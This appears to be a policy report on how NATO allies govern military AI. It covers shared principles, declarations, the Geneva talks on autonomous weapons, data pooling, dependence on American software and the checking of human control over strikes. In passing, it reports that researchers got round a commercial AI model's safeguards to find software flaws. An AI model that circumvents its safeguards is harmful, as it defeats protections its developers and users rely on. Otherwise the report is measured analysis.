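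Johnson hoped that allies would eventually accept each other's certificates. He said the Pentagon might not have to retest a model that a partner had certified through a process aligned with the American one. His office's slides, in CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), present the toolkit as a common framework for "shared assurance cases". An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a particular use.

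Of these arrangements, mutual recognition comes closest to making interoperability a reward for keeping constraints. A partner with a recognised certificate could connect its software to the coalition's network quickly, while one without a certificate would have to wait for someone to test it. In a short campaign, a long wait might be as bad as a refusal. But the reward would go mainly to smaller partners that want to join an American network, because the United States already owns the network and can connect its own software without anyone else's certificate.

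### The Political Declaration

The United States also sought promises from states outside NATO. It launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a final text that November. By late 2024, more than 50 states had endorsed it, including most NATO members but not China or Russia.

Its measures resemble NATO's principles but give more detail on how a military should organise itself. Endorsing states agree that they should review AI capabilities for compliance with international law and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, such as weapons. They should train operators to understand a system's limits so that they don't trust its output uncritically. They should also give each system a well-defined use, test it for that use, and make sure they can disengage or deactivate it if it behaves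 unexpectedly.

Training and senior oversight could make a real difference to the ranking program. An officer who knew it performed badly in snow would have a reason to question its first choice in January. But the declaration doesn't set a minimum time for that officer to think or ban any type of autonomous weapon. The final text also omitted a measure from an early version on keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

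The declaration gives a foreign partner no right to inspect a system. Under it, endorsing states should make their methods, data sources and documentation open to audit by their own defence personnel. An American auditor could therefore examine an American drone program, while an ally hosting the drones would have to rely on a summary. The declaration also does not oblige anyone to withhold help from a system that fails the audit, or from a state that never carries one out.

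Its standing in Washington is unclear. The United States has opposed or stayed out of several similar initiatives since 2025. In 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI whose practical step was to convene informal exchanges in Geneva. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it.

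The methods behind the declaration are still present in the American military. In February 2026 Tradewind AI, a website for companies and officials involved in defence AI, was still offering the Responsible AI Toolkit, updated to refer to the Department of War. The Pentagon may therefore continue to follow many of the measures at home without promoting them abroad. That would be better for civilians than dropping them, but it would leave allies less able to hold the United States to its promise to them.

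### Three summits and a shorter list of signatures

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also includes companies, academics and campaigners. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, compares support for the three outcome documents. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives a later list of endorsements for the third document.

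| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), the A Coruña document, invites governments and others to put testing requirements into procurement, tie each system to the uses it has been tested for, and keep audit trails throughout the system's life. It says that decision-support software should assist human judgement, not replace it, and that the right degree of human involvement depends on the operation, the system's capabilities and factors such as the operator's fatigue.

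An audit trail would be valuable to the host of the drones, but the document doesn't call for the drones' owner to share it. Under the document, governments should exchange information about their policies, oversight arrangements, and methods of legal review and risk assessment. They may also consider visiting one another's facilities. All of this is voluntary, and much of it applies only where consistent with national security. The host might therefore learn how its ally reviews weapons in general without seeing the review of the drones on its runway.

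Only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the document on the day. Delegates cited in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said some governments hesitated because of tensions between the United States and its European allies. By July 2026, 24 of NATO's 32 members had endorsed the document. The eight that had not were the United States, Poland, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

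Fear of abandonment might explain some of these absences. Poland and the Baltic states depend heavily on American protection, and signing a document that Washington had declined to sign could have looked unhelpful. They had also just decided to leave the landmine treaty to give their forces more freedom against Russia, so they may have wanted fewer restrictions. Neither explanation fits Finland, which also left the treaty and has a long border with Russia, but endorsed the A Coruña document.

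The document's mild wording did not persuade the Americans. The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that advised the process, had recommended a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons and a permanent forum for dialogue, but RSIS notes that the final text included neither. In 2025 Britain, France and the United States voted against a UN resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems. All three had said separately that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they may have been objecting more to outside rules than to the practice.

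### Geneva, November 2026

The UN talks on autonomous weapons could eventually produce a firmer commitment. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A binding protocol on autonomous weapons could give a partner a definite list of prohibited systems to cite. But the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol.

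NATO members have disagreed about such a protocol for years. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted 40 countries that wanted new law, including NATO members Croatia and Spain. The United States proposed a code of conduct instead and, with Russia, India and Israel, was mainly responsible for stopping negotiations. In 2023 Germany and the United States voted for the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, as nd's *Große Mehrheit gegen Kampfroboter* reported, while Turkey abstained. That resolution asked only for a report, and when supporters wanted a mandate for treaty talks the next year, the United States strongly opposed it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

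American opposition to binding rules is therefore old, but since 2021 the United States has also become less willing to support broad statements of concern. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the five states that voted against it. No other NATO member voted against it.

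The United States had also been trying to influence the draft that experts were preparing for Geneva. A senior diplomat cited in Defense News' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) said in September that the US position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States had formally approached at least six countries to win support for its view of the text. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments, and RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that they removed a requirement for a person to check military targets identified by AI before a strike.

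That deletion matters more to the claim than most of the speeches. The host of the drones might insist on a constraint like a human check before each strike. Here the lead nation wanted it left out of a common text, and other governments needed that nation's consent for any such text. Before the conference, the expert group reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, though not on whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

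Before the review conference began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had also proposed that it launch negotiations on binding rules. Belgium was the only NATO member among them. The conference opened on 16 November 2026 with a dispute over its agenda, because Russia objected to the role of observers such as the European Union. The United States then proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

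Delegates reached a compromise early on 21 November that gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. But in Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International accused governments of putting off the decision for two more years.

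Press accounts conflict over whether France and Germany wanted binding rules. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, relaying NPR, lists France, Germany and Italy among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating such rules. But Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, lists France and Germany with Britain and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. The same report says European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one.

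Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that France was seeking a mix of binding and non-binding provisions. That may be part of the explanation, since a reporter could describe this position as either support for binding rules or resistance to them. Turkey's position is clearer because Defense News had also listed it in September among the countries that shared Washington's preference for guidelines.

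The division therefore also runs within Europe. An American planner trying to predict which allies would object to an autonomous weapon could learn something from Belgium's position but little from Germany's. The delegates in Geneva agreed only to keep working, so the outcome gives no government a new reason to refuse an ally's system until at least 2028.

### Can soft promises shape what militaries buy?

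Some of these promises could have an early practical effect through procurement contracts. For example, a contract can put "traceability" into practice by requiring the supplier to provide a log showing which images led to each recommendation. The American toolkit is meant partly for acquisition teams, and the A Coruña document encourages governments to put testing requirements into procurement. If several allies asked for the same log, a supplier would have a good reason to build it into the standard product. The log would then exist even if a later government lost interest in traceability.

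Shared principles also make certain questions easier to ask. The host of the drones can ask its ally what conditions it has tested them in, and present this as a routine question under the reliability principle. The ally has already agreed that systems need well-defined uses and testing, so declining to answer would be awkward. In the simple model, an informative answer raises q, the extent to which dropping the constraint makes the host more likely to refuse.

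Little public evidence shows how often any of this happens, though. The toolkit is a self-evaluation, and its availability does not show that any project team has changed or abandoned a system because of the result. NATO's project leaders also assess their own work. Self-assessments can catch honest mistakes, particularly early in development, but they are weak evidence for a partner that doubts the system owner's judgement.

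The vagueness of the texts is a more serious weakness. If the host wants an officer to spend ten minutes on each target and its ally thinks one minute is enough, both can claim that their human involvement is "appropriate". The ally could even use the agreed principles to resist the host, by replying that its drones already meet the alliance's baseline and that the host's extra condition hinders interoperability. A baseline meant as a minimum would then become the most a partner could reasonably ask for.

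Nonbinding promises are also easy to drop. The United States endorsed the documents from The Hague and Seoul but not the one from A Coruña, and it didn't have to withdraw from anything. Allies can leave binding treaties too, and five have recently left treaties on landmines or cluster munitions. But they had to give six months' notice, which gave their partners time to object or change their plans.

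A host that wants more certainty can add conditions to the agreement that lets the drones use its airfield. It could ask for test results from similar terrain and a log of approvals, citing NATO's principles as the reason. The host would have to add the ten-minute rule itself, along with the right to close the runway if the ally breaks it.

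## What does an AI-enabled force need from its partners, and who depends on whom?

An ally will accept an airfield host's conditions only if flying from somewhere else would be worse. AI changes how much each side needs the other. Software for finding targets works better with data from many sensors in many places, so partners have more to offer. But much of that software, and the computing it runs on, comes from American companies, so partners also depend more on American suppliers.

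### Raw data and finished reports

To find missile sites in satellite images, a program first has to learn from images of known sites. It then needs a steady supply of new images in a format it can read. Lin-Greenberg argued in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that allies could help supply such data, since some are better placed to gather it on a common rival. A state on Russia's border, for example, might have ten winters of photographs of the same air-defence unit in the snow, while the lead nation has mostly images of desert.

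Governments prefer to share finished intelligence, such as a briefing or a report that draws on several sources. An analyst can write that an air-defence battery has moved to a certain wood without disclosing whether a satellite, an intercepted call or an informant revealed its location. AI systems may instead need the raw data, and far more of it. Another country could use the technical details in raw images and intercepts to work out what a sensor can detect and what it misses. Governments are therefore least willing to share the data that AI makes most valuable.

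Governments also worry about how their partners will use the data they share. Lin-Greenberg notes that Turkey may have targeted Kurdish forces in northern Syria using intelligence its partners had shared for the fight against Islamic State. AI could make such misuse harder to notice. A government might share radar recordings for air defence, and its ally's engineers might later use them to train a program that picks targets on the ground.

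Some allies have exchanged raw data for decades. In a 1946 agreement on signals intelligence, Britain and the United States promised to give each other all raw traffic "continuously, currently, and without request". Their Five Eyes group also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But NATO has 32 members, and each extra source of data gives an enemy another opportunity to corrupt what the allies share. An enemy could slip fake or flawed images into the archive of the member with the weakest security, and every member's program might then miss a launcher or mistake a civilian building for a depot. A lead nation may therefore refuse data that a partner is willing to share.

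A partner keeps more bargaining power when it supplies data for live use than when it supplies data for training. It can switch off a live feed, but once engineers have trained a model on its archive, deleting the files doesn't change the model. A government that wants a say over an ally's system should therefore settle its conditions before it hands over the archive.

### What Link 16 throws away

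Radar is an example of why raw data is worth having. NATO forces exchange battlefield data over Link 16, a secure standard. *NATO's digital arsenal*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, explains that each ship or air-defence battery must first turn its radar echoes, or "plots", into confirmed targets, or "tracks". Only the tracks go onto the network, because raw data would have overwhelmed the computers of the 1990s, when engineers developed the standard. Each system discards as clutter any echoes it can't confidently identify.

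Some of those echoes may come from real aircraft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two radars watch the same area, which their software divides into 10,000 cells, and that clutter produces a false echo in one cell out of a hundred on every sweep. Each radar then shows about 100 false echoes, and nobody could pick out a small drone among them. If the clutter at the two radars is unrelated, both will show a false echo in the same cell only about once per sweep. A drone that both radars detect is now one of about two candidates instead of one of about a hundred. A third radar would cut the false matches to about one every hundred sweeps. The radars' echoes can't be compared this way if each country's system has already discarded the weak ones.

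Pooling therefore makes small partners more useful. A state with one old radar adds little to a network that shares tracks, because a neighbour's better radar will usually have confirmed the same aircraft. But its weak echoes, when pooled, could complete a detection that no other country could make alone. This advantage shrinks as more partners join. In the example, a fourth radar would hardly improve on three, so the lead nation could lose any one of the four without much harm.

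Pooling also makes it harder for a partner to keep its data out of particular attacks. A country that sends a track knows which aircraft it has reported, but when a detection combines weak echoes from five countries, none of them may know that its radar contributed to a strike. A government that wanted to restrict how its data was used would need software that tagged every echo with those restrictions, or it would have to leave the pool.

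Ukraine's command system, Delta, already combines drone footage, radar returns and intercepted signals from across Ukraine's armed forces, whoever made the equipment. ECFR thinks commentators underrate Delta's part in Ukraine's battlefield progress in 2026. European forces' systems are much more divided. A French radar may be unable to send raw data to an Israeli command system simply because two manufacturers wrote incompatible software. Ukraine had an advantage that NATO lacks, because one government could order all its forces onto one system.

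### The cloud and the eastern flank

When NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 8 July 2026, they wrote in *The Ankara Summit Declaration*: "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models." They also promised to invest in uncrewed systems, which include drones. The leaders called only the cloud "interoperable", so two members could buy drones that can't exchange data and still keep the promise. ECFR nonetheless treats the commitments as a pledge to make the drones, the cloud and the models all work together. The leaders set no conditions on how members may use the AI models, and they did not mention NATO's own Principles of Responsible Use.

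Allies can share a cloud without putting all their data in a single store that everyone can search. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* recommends that allies keep ownership of their data, share the processing, and control who receives the results. It argues that NATO has enough sensors and that the real problems are speed, integration and trust.

The most concrete project is the Eastern Flank DeterrenceInitiative, a digital battlefield network meant to watch the borders with Russia and Belarus, from northern Finland to the Black Sea, with thousands of drones, sensors and satellites linked by AI. The Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, citing Politico, describes it as a first line of defence that would detect incursions and repel attacks, with tanks, jets and artillery behind it. A "data backbone" is being developed to connect allies' incompatible computer and command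 systems so that a sensor reading can go quickly to whichever weapon or operator needs it. At present, a reading travels up to a decision-maker and back down.

NATO has connected separate networks before. In Afghanistan, its planners drafted intelligence-sharing agreements and built a common network so that headquarters and troops in a force drawn from more than three dozen states could exchange information. The new network is also supposed to speed up the use of weapons, so governments have more reason to care about who approves which actions.

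The backbone's product manager, Major Ben Schiff of the US Army, says that people will choose what the drones hit. He wants to automate the dull parts of a flight, such as circling in search of targets, because no army has a million pilots for a million drones. His description fits an autonomous weapon as well as a decision-support system, because a person can choose the target in both cases. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who heads Allied Command Transformation, has described autonomous Ukrainian munitions that find a target without further human intervention once a soldier has described it.

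Governments may also make the decision in advance. Lin-Greenberg notes that NATO considered letting lower-level commanders fire at incoming ballistic missiles under pre-agreed rules, because ministers could not confer while a missile was in the air. Allies might reasonably do the same for a drone swarm crossing the Estonian border, but people would then exercise their judgment mostly when writing the rules.

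Allies would also have to agree on how confident an AI model must be before it reports a target. According to Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026), Major General Paul Lynch, a British officer and senior NATO intelligence official, told an industry conference in May that sharing AI-processed intelligence raises questions about whose model to use, with what training data and at what confidence threshold. The threshold constrains what the network reports. A network that reports launchers only when it is 95 per cent confident will miss some that it would report at 60 per cent, but at the lower threshold it will also mistake more delivery vans for launchers. Lynch wants one common AI model and interface for the whole alliance. That would make sharing easier, but members would then need either a single threshold or a way for each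 country to apply its own.

### Sharing data without showing it

On 25 November 2026, Vandier told journalists in Brussels that AI could help allies' weapon systems exchange information beyond what today's technical standards allow. He said NATO already had the technology but lacked the ability to share classified data at scale, according to Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*. Lynch had described a similar problem with pictures and data that NATO members buy from companies, which they were still sharing through exceptions and workarounds.

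Boursorama's *L'IA, qui bouleverse déjà la façon de faire la guerre* reports that Vandier's solution is for allies to share less, since one does not always need another's whole "library". AI could pick out the useful information, mask the sensitive parts and pass on only what the operation requires. A frontline state could, for instance, send the position and a cropped picture of one lorry, without the technical data that would reveal how good the state's camera is.

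This should make cautious governments more willing to share, but it also moves them partway back to sharing finished intelligence. The details that reveal a sensor's quality may be the same ones another country's program needs. For example, partners can't combine weak echoes that a filter has removed.

Lin-Greenberg suggested a different technique, secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. It is already used in medicine and finance. In the radar example, the three countries would learn that their echoes matched in one cell but not what else the other radars had picked up. This keeps more of the benefit of pooling. But such calculations generally take much longer than ordinary ones, which is a problem when the target is moving.

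Both methods make it harder for a partner to check what it receives. The Dutch approved the bombing of Hawija without seeing enough of the American intelligence behind it. A partner that receives a target with the evidence masked would be in much the same position, except that the software would be designed to withhold the evidence.

The remarks by Lynch and Vandier are also some evidence against the claim that partners use their data to keep an ally's AI within limits. Both described secrecy and outdated policy as the obstacle to sharing data. In the press accounts, neither mentioned a government that withheld data because it disliked how an ally's software chose targets. If secrecy is the main reason for withholding data, a lead nation that loosened its constraints would lose little data, and better masking would give it more without changing any rule.

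### NATO's American software

Partners also depend on the AI-enabled force. In 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System from Palantir, an American company, to improve its intelligence, targeting, planning and battlefield awareness. The purchase took six months, one of the fastest in the alliance's history, according to ERR's *NATO tippjuht*, an Estonian report based on an interview in Politico. Admiral Pierre Vandier, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Transformation, said that to his knowledge Palantir had no real competitor.

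Vandier is trying to keep NATO from depending on one supplier. He wants companies to build systems that work together, so that members can change suppliers, and he wants Europeans to own and control the data they process. Owning the data would help a government move to another program, but the government would still need a suitable program to move to. Vandier also pointed out that Europe does not make many of the chips it relies on. He said European companies have to show that they can offer something useful within months or years, not a decade. Germany had recently preferred a French company, ChapsVision, to Palantir.

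Vandier expects NATO to need commercial cloud providers such as Microsoft, Oracle and Google, but he called keeping secrets in a commercial cloud a major problem.

Sharing an American program can help a cautious partner. European officers who use Maven every day will know its weaknesses better than officers who only receive its output, and they can ask the Americans sharper questions. But the partner also starts to build its staff work, training and data around the program. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* recommends that allies keep secondary systems and rehearse with them. The recommendation deals mainly with enemy attacks, but a working alternative would also make it easier for a partner to say no to an ally.

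### The June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could stop foreigners from using American AI. The American company Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for cyber defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

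On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available.

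The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that older and weaker models could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government soon relented. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that officials approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and that users around the world regained access to Fable on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the first group to get Mythos consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Anthropic was still in talks with the government about access for its international partners.

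The episode was not an attempt to punish allies, since American users lost access too. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited the security of "international partners and allies" in a post supporting the government's position, which is reproduced in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. But the order did not exempt allies, and American organisations got Mythos back first. In early July the European Commission was still hoping to negotiate access to the Mythos programme, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which presents the restrictions as part of a transactional approach to alliances. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos at first.

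This supports only limited conclusions about targeting software. The models had been out for three days, too short a time for any ally to build its air defences around them. A program that a defence ministry runs on its own computers is also harder to switch off from abroad. Still, a European minister considering refusing an American request now has a recent example of Washington cutting off foreign access to American AI within hours. That example also gives the minister a reason to buy from someone else.

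### What each side could do without

The table gives a rough judgement of how hard it would be for each side to replace the other's help once a campaign has started.

| What the operation needs | Main supplier | Possible substitute | How hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfields and overflight close to the target | Host nation | Another host, or longer flights with tankers | Hard where the location is unusual |
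| Live readings from ground radars near a border | Frontline ally | Aircraft and satellites | Fairly hard |
| Training data already shared | Any ally | None needed | The lead nation already has it |
| Ordinary satellite images | Allies and companies | Another company | Easy |
| Targeting software | US companies | European or Ukrainian systems | Hard for most of Europe |
| Large-scale cloud computing | US companies | National data centres | Hard to do quickly |

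The United States can most easily do without help from partners that it could also buy from private companies. Some companies at Lynch's conference track Russian activity in the Bering Strait, and some had helped to establish the damage to Iranian nuclear sites after the American strikes of 2025. A partner that mainly contributes ordinary satellite pictures probably has little leverage over an ally's AI, while one with a radar on a hill thirty kilometres from the Russian border has more. But Russia threatens that partner more than the United States, so switching off the radar feed would hurt the partner's own defence first.

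Territory is harder to replace. Before NATO's Ankara summit, the Pentagon announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe. PBS's *What to know about NATO's summit in Turkey* reports that the review was looking at whether the United States had full access to bases and airspace. NATO has no overall agreement with the United States on such access, though some members have their own agreements. The review suggests that the United States still needs allied territory, so President Donald Trump's statement in June 2026 that it needed nothing from its allies except loyalty is better understood as a bargaining position. This leaves open whether allies have used bases as leverage, and whether AI had anything to do with it.

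Europeans depend less on American weapons than they did, but how much less is disputed. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, and its American commander in Europe, General Alexus Grynkewich, said before the Ankara summit that Europeans had made up for the capabilities Washington was withdrawing, except strategic bombers. Friends of Europe's *The NATO Summit in Ankara* adds that commanders were looking for workarounds where Europe had no equivalent. But European Policy Centre's *NATO delivers in Ankara, but the Alliance's European shift is just beginning* says some of the new systems may arrive only towards the end of the decade. Both accounts could be right, because filling a gap in a defence plan can be much quicker than building the aircraft or software.

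On present evidence, the United States depends on its allies mainly for places to operate from, and they depend on it mainly for software. This makes a trade possible, but a host can close a runway for one campaign and open it for the next, while a country that loses its targeting software loses it for everything, including the defence of its own territory. That risk makes a partner less likely to refuse the United States access, whatever it thinks of American military AI.

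### Does the architect set the rules?

An architecture, in this sense, is the common set of formats, connections and rules that lets different programs and machines work together. Lin-Greenberg expected countries that master military AI to strongly influence an alliance's norms and standards. These countries need not be big. Estonia, whose armed forces are small, used its expertise in cyber warfare to take a leading part in shaping NATO's cyber doctrine.

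A partner could keep a rule requiring two officers' approval within an American architecture, but the message format would need a field for the second approval. Without one, the partner could still apply the rule at its own headquarters, but the coalition's software could not enforce it or show that the partner had followed it. Similarly, a country may allow its radar data to support air defence but not strikes on ground targets, and that restriction can travel with the data only if the designers provided a label for it. The designers therefore have a lot of influence over which constraints are practical, even if they don't choose among them.

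Whoever maintains the software also has influence. The United States has developed the Government Reference Architecture, a common software foundation for drones from different manufacturers. The US Air Force manages its integration, updates and distribution. Although the software is nominally open source, developers at two European drone makers told ECFR that they could not see the code for substantial parts of it. A European force that adopted it unchanged couldn't verify everything it made the drones do. If an update removed a step in which a drone waits for an operator, the force might learn of the change only from the drone's behaviour.

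American control can also make a partner's rules stricter. The United States restricts military exports through its International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover software and data as well as weapons. Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, but Ukraine at first could not fire them at targets inside Russia's recognised borders, because the planning software and data fell under the American rules. Technical dependence made this constraint enforceable. But the constraint served Washington's view of how far the war should spread, and a cautious ally can conclude from it only that the owner of the software is able to impose limits, not that it will.

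### Open standards or a European system

ECFR proposes that NATO build its cloud and command systems on code that every participating government can read and that an independent multinational body certifies and distributes. Its model is the Linux operating system, which many companies adapt while a foundation maintains the core. ECFR thinks that if the United States refuses, the European Union should build its own architecture with Canada, Norway, Britain and Ukraine. It accepts that this would be expensive but thinks that giving up control could be worse.

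The case for Europe relying less on the United States rests partly on doubts about Washington's reliability. ECFR lists the American tariffs on Europe, the threats to annex Greenland and the suspension of intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025. The case also rests on freedom of action, since Europeans may one day want to run an operation that the United States opposes.

Neither reason has much to do with keeping people in control of weapons. A European architecture could let a drone attack without human approval as easily as an American architecture could. But it would change who can insist on that approval. Under a multinational body, a country such as Belgium could object to an update before its forces received it, though members on the eastern flank that want faster weapons might outvote it.

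A separate European system could also weaken Europe's influence on American practice. If European forces no longer depended on American software, their governments could refuse American requests with less fear. But if the two systems exchanged little data, the United States would have less to lose from a refusal, and it would probably rely more on the allies that still used its system. A shared open standard partly avoids this problem, because Europeans could change suppliers without leaving the network.

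Money and habit are the practical obstacles to a European architecture. Many governments still award defence contracts to their own companies, which the European Policy Centre blames for keeping the industry fragmented and expensive. The result might be several national architectures that connect badly. There are some signs that buying habits are changing. Many of the high-profile deals in Ankara favoured European over American technology, including NATO's purchase of ten Swedish GlobalEye surveillance aircraft, according to Istanbul Policy Center's *Assessing Ankara* (2026).

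When making purchases like these, governments can also ask suppliers for readable code, a label for national restrictions and a field for each approval.

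## How could one ally check that another's systems are under human control?

A message field recording each approval would let a host government see that an officer had clicked "approve" before a drone attacked, but not whether the officer had looked at the target. An ally that wants to verify human control has to check separately that a person can stop the system, that a person approved the action, and that this person had the time and information to refuse.

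A trial can show whether a person can stop the system. Testers launch a drone, have an operator order it to abort, and time how long it takes to turn away. They need to repeat this with a jammed radio link, several drones at once, and an operator near the end of a long shift. According to *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), meaningful human control is a legal and engineering requirement but "not yet a validated interface", and only defence agencies with access to real operators can test override and abort mechanisms properly. The ally being checked may therefore lack good evidence that its own systems are under human control.

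To check approval, the host needs a record of each strike that lists the approving officer, the target, the time and the software version. It also needs some assurance that nobody added the record afterwards. And it has to compare the approval with what the weapon hit, because an officer may approve a strike on a warehouse and the drone may attack the building next door.

It is much harder to establish whether the officer could really have refused. The host could ask how long the officer had the file open, whether the officer saw anything besides the program's summary, and how often officers refuse targets. All of this evidence is ambiguous. For example, a team that never refuses a target may be approving by habit, or its program may choose targets well.

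### A thousand strikes in a day

Outsiders can count strikes, but they can't judge human control from the pace of a campaign alone, because the time available for each decision also depends on how many teams share the work. War on the Rocks derived a figure of 86 seconds per decision from a thousand strikes a day against Iran, which would apply only if a single team handled them all. If 20 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each would handle 50 strikes a day and have about 29 minutes for each. Even seven teams could give every target the ten minutes that the host of the drones wants.

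The average can conceal rushed reviews, though. If the teams spend one minute on half the targets and 57 minutes on the rest, the average is still 29 minutes, but 500 targets get far less attention than the host asked for. And if all 20 teams send their recommendations to one commander for approval, he again has only 86 seconds per target, even if he never sleeps.

Officers may also have approved many of the targets long before the strikes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, recalls planners telling him in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. If officers had approved 800 of the thousand targets in advance, each of the 20 teams would have only ten decisions to make on the day, with nearly two and a half hours per decision. The host would then want to know whether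 anyone had checked that those 800 buildings were still in military use.

The same tempo is therefore compatible with careful review and with almost none. To tell the difference, an ally would need to know:

- how many targets officers approved in advance, and who rechecked them;
- how many teams worked, and whether every decision passed through one person;
- how review times varied from target to target;
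- what the reviewers could see apart from the program's recommendation;
- how many proposed targets they refused;
- whether a weapon could switch to another target after approval.

If the answers show that staff had too little time, an ally that chose the pace of the war can't use that pace as an excuse. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets is still responsible for taking the precautions the law requires.

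Press reports are a poor substitute for these facts. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) repeats accounts of officers who spent as little as twenty seconds approving an AI targeting system's output, mainly checking a demographic characteristic. But in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong about Lavender, a program Israel used in Gaza to suggest targets. They think its use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, an ally who timed the reviewers would have missed the more important decision, which was what confidence level to accept.

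### Do reviewers catch the program's mistakes?

An officer with 29 minutes may still agree with whatever the program recommends. Such overreliance on a machine's advice is called automation bias. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested for it among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in nine countries in 2022.

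Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After they answered, most received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, including trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice is wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts that cadets follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. If a program proposed 1,000 targets and 50 were wrong, reviewers who performed like the cadets would let about four of the wrong ones through, and reviewers who performed like the public about nine.

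A real targeting cell could easily do worse than the cadets. The cadets answered before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a target list usually sees the program's choice first. They were also students identifying aircraft in a 12-minute survey, while targeting staff may be tired from reviewing dozens of targets in a day. The experiment also didn't measure whether people notice what a program leaves out, which matters because the program may determine which options a commander sees. War on the Rocks calls this problem the "triage trap".

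Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials suggests that the count includes people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change. Rejecting correct advice can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues note that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected this and shot it down. An ally checking human control should therefore look at good recommendations that officers refused as well as bad ones they accepted.

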